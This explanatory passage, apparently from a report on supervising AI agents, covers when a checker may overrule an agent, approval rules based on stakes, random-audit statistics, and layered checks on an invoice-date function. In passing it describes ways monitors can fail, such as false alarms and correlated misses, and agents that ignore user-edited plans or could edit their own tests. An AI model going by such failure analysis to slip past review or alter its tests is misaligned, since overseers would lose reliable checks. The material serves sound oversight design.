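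When a checker disagrees with an agent, asking a person is usually safer than letting the checker overrule the agent. In one experiment in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), a reviewer with broad powers, running Alibaba's Qwen model, corrected two wrong answers but spoiled seven right ones. With a gate restricting when it could intervene, the reviewer corrected one answer and spoiled none. A Mistral reviewer with broad powers corrected six answers and spoiled four, but changed none with the gate. The test used only 96 artificial tasks per model, but self-correction involves the same trade-off between fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones.

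### Stakes, plans and requests for help

A team can often judge the stakes before the agent begins, so this method doesn't depend on any model recognizing its own mistakes. Ghanem limits autonomy for each type of action based on how much harm an error would do, how quickly someone could undo it, whether a person has time to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Under these rules, a person approves each change to login or encryption code and always decides on changes to the specification. A security system may block a suspicious source of traffic by itself if the block expires automatically and people audit a sample afterward.

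Microsoft researchers built similar distinctions into *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents that use the web. Scrolling a page never needs approval, and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button might be harmless or place an order, so a model determines whether approval is needed. In a study with 12 users, half thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval, while several wanted to approve payments. Their preference fits the review rule, since removing an item from a cart is easy.

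Rules based on stakes depend on someone having sorted the actions correctly. A one-line edit to a settings file may look trivial but stop every payment a company makes. Marking too many actions as risky, on the other hand, produces so many review requests that people stop reading them. Jarmak points out that a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate raises 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions.

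Fixed checkpoints are easier to run because they don't need a score. Jarmak recommends placing them where a person can still change the outcome, since a check after deployment can only document what happened. Reviewing the agent's plan is a good way to catch misunderstandings about what the user wants early. Participants who tried *Magentic-UI* often edited its plans to add their own preferences, although the agent didn't always follow the changes. But someone who approves the step "find the aquarium's ticket prices" can't know that the agent will take the prices from the wrong website. This happened in the study, and the participant who noticed it decided to trust the result anyway.

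An agent can also ask for help when it gets stuck. The researchers tested this on 162 questions that require web searches and files, with a language model playing the user.

| Setup | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| Simulated user running a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% | 10% |

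So a little help at the right moment can be very valuable. But the simulated user with notes also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none, and in some cases its hints gave the answer away. A real user may not have such notes or may be unavailable when the agent asks. Requests for help also share the main weakness of confidence routing, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Claude Code's auto mode has the same weakness, since it turns to the user only after its classifier has blocked several actions.

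### What a random audit can establish

Random selection is the only one of the five methods that can estimate how many errors the others miss, because it gives work that raised no suspicion a known chance of being checked. The other four send people work that someone already had a reason to suspect.

If the true error rate is e, the chance that n randomly drawn items are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, 300 audited items would all be correct only about 5% of the time, so 300 clean results put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only a share d of errors, the chance of a clean audit becomes (1 − d × e)ⁿ, and the upper limit on the error rate rises.

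| Result of auditing 300 random items | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| No faults found, auditors notice all faults | 1.0% |
| One fault found, auditors notice all faults | 1.6% |
| No faults found, auditors notice half | 2.0% |
| No faults found, auditors notice 13.6% | 7.3% |

Supporting the 0.5% error rate in this section's first example would take about 600 audits that find no faults, or 1,200 if auditors notice half of the faults. At $50 each, the audits would cost $30,000 to $60,000, so a small team may have to build up its sample over many months.

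A team can estimate d by planting faults, as Ghanem recommends. If auditors find 20 of 40 planted faults, the best estimate of d is 50%, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 34%. At 34%, 300 clean audits would support an upper limit no better than 2.9%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make that limit too low.

The sample doesn't have to be uniform. Jarmak advises including many cases where a monitor is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the normal mix of work. Suppose payment changes are 10% of all changes, and a team audits 100 of them and 100 others. If it finds four faults among the payment changes and one among the others, the estimated overall error rate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.3%, compared with 2.5% without weighting.

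### One task through every layer

The methods work best together because each has a different weakness. In the earlier example, an agent writes a function to read dates on British customers' invoices. The company might use those dates to decide when to charge late fees.

Before the agent starts, someone in the accounts department approves a short specification that includes the line "05/03/2026 means 5 March". The company turns the specification into tests and stores them where the agent can't edit them. The agent's first version reads the date as 3 May and fails the tests, so the agent fixes it. An AI reviewer then reads the specification in a fresh context and runs the code on unusual inputs. It finds that "05/03/26" produces a date in the year 26, and the agent fixes that too.

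A risk rule now sends the change to a person, because a mistake could charge customers money they don't owe. Gibbs (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, suggests giving the reviewer the requirements, the check results and any unresolved questions along with the code. For this task, the company could add 20 real invoices beside the dates that the function read from them. Jarmak prefers questions with specific, checkable answers over "Have you reviewed this?", so the form asks which customers' invoices the function might misread. The accountant remembers that one British customer sends its invoices from an office in New York, which writes dates with the month first. The automated checks couldn't have found this, because they all relied on the specification.

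If the change had affected only the color of a button, it would have gone ahead without human review, with a small chance of a random audit.

Suppose that 1,000 changes of all kinds go through these layers, and that the agent fixes every fault it is told about without causing another. The rates below are invented.

| Layer | What it does | Wrong changes left if misses are unrelated | Wrong changes left if misses have a correlation of 0.4 |
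|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request only | Agent gets 20% wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Agreed specification | Prevents a quarter of the errors | 150 | 150 |
| Tests the agent can't edit | Catch 60% | 60 | 60 |
| AI reviewer | Catches 50% | 30 | 44.7 |
| Risk rule | Selects 200 changes with 40% of the remaining errors | 30 | 44.7 |
| Human review of those 200 | Catches 50% | 24 | 41.2 |
| Random audit of 40 of the other 800 | Catches 50% of the faults in the sample | 23.6 | 41.0 |

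The last column applies the formula for joint misses to the same catch rates. The AI reviewer catches half of all wrong changes, but only about a quarter of those that got past the tests. The person catches about a fifth of those that got past both, so the same layers leave almost three-quarters more errors. A correlation of 0.4 is about what Shi and colleagues measured between people and models. Tests and an AI reviewer may be less correlated than that, and the total would then fall between the two columns.

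Human review removes only a few errors in either column, but the ones it removes are expensive. Suppose each error costs $10,000 among the 200 risky changes and $1,000 among the rest. Reviewing the 200 risky changes costs $10,000, or $50 each, and avoids $60,000 in losses if misses are unrelated or about $34,500 if they are correlated. Reviewing one of the other 800 changes would also cost $50 but save only about $11 on average.

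By the same rule, the random audit loses money, because it costs $2,000 and avoids about $450 in losses. The company runs it to check whether its assumptions are right. If the auditors found four faults in 40 changes, when these rates predict an average of less than one, the company would know that its estimate of p was far too low.

But an audit can mislead when the auditors tend to miss the same faults as the earlier checks. They would then report an average of only 0.26 faults per 40 changes, compared with 0.45 if the misses were unrelated, even though the unreviewed changes would contain about 50% more faults. Planted faults would reveal the problem only if they resembled the ones that get past every other check, so the best source for them is the company's record of mistakes that customers found first.
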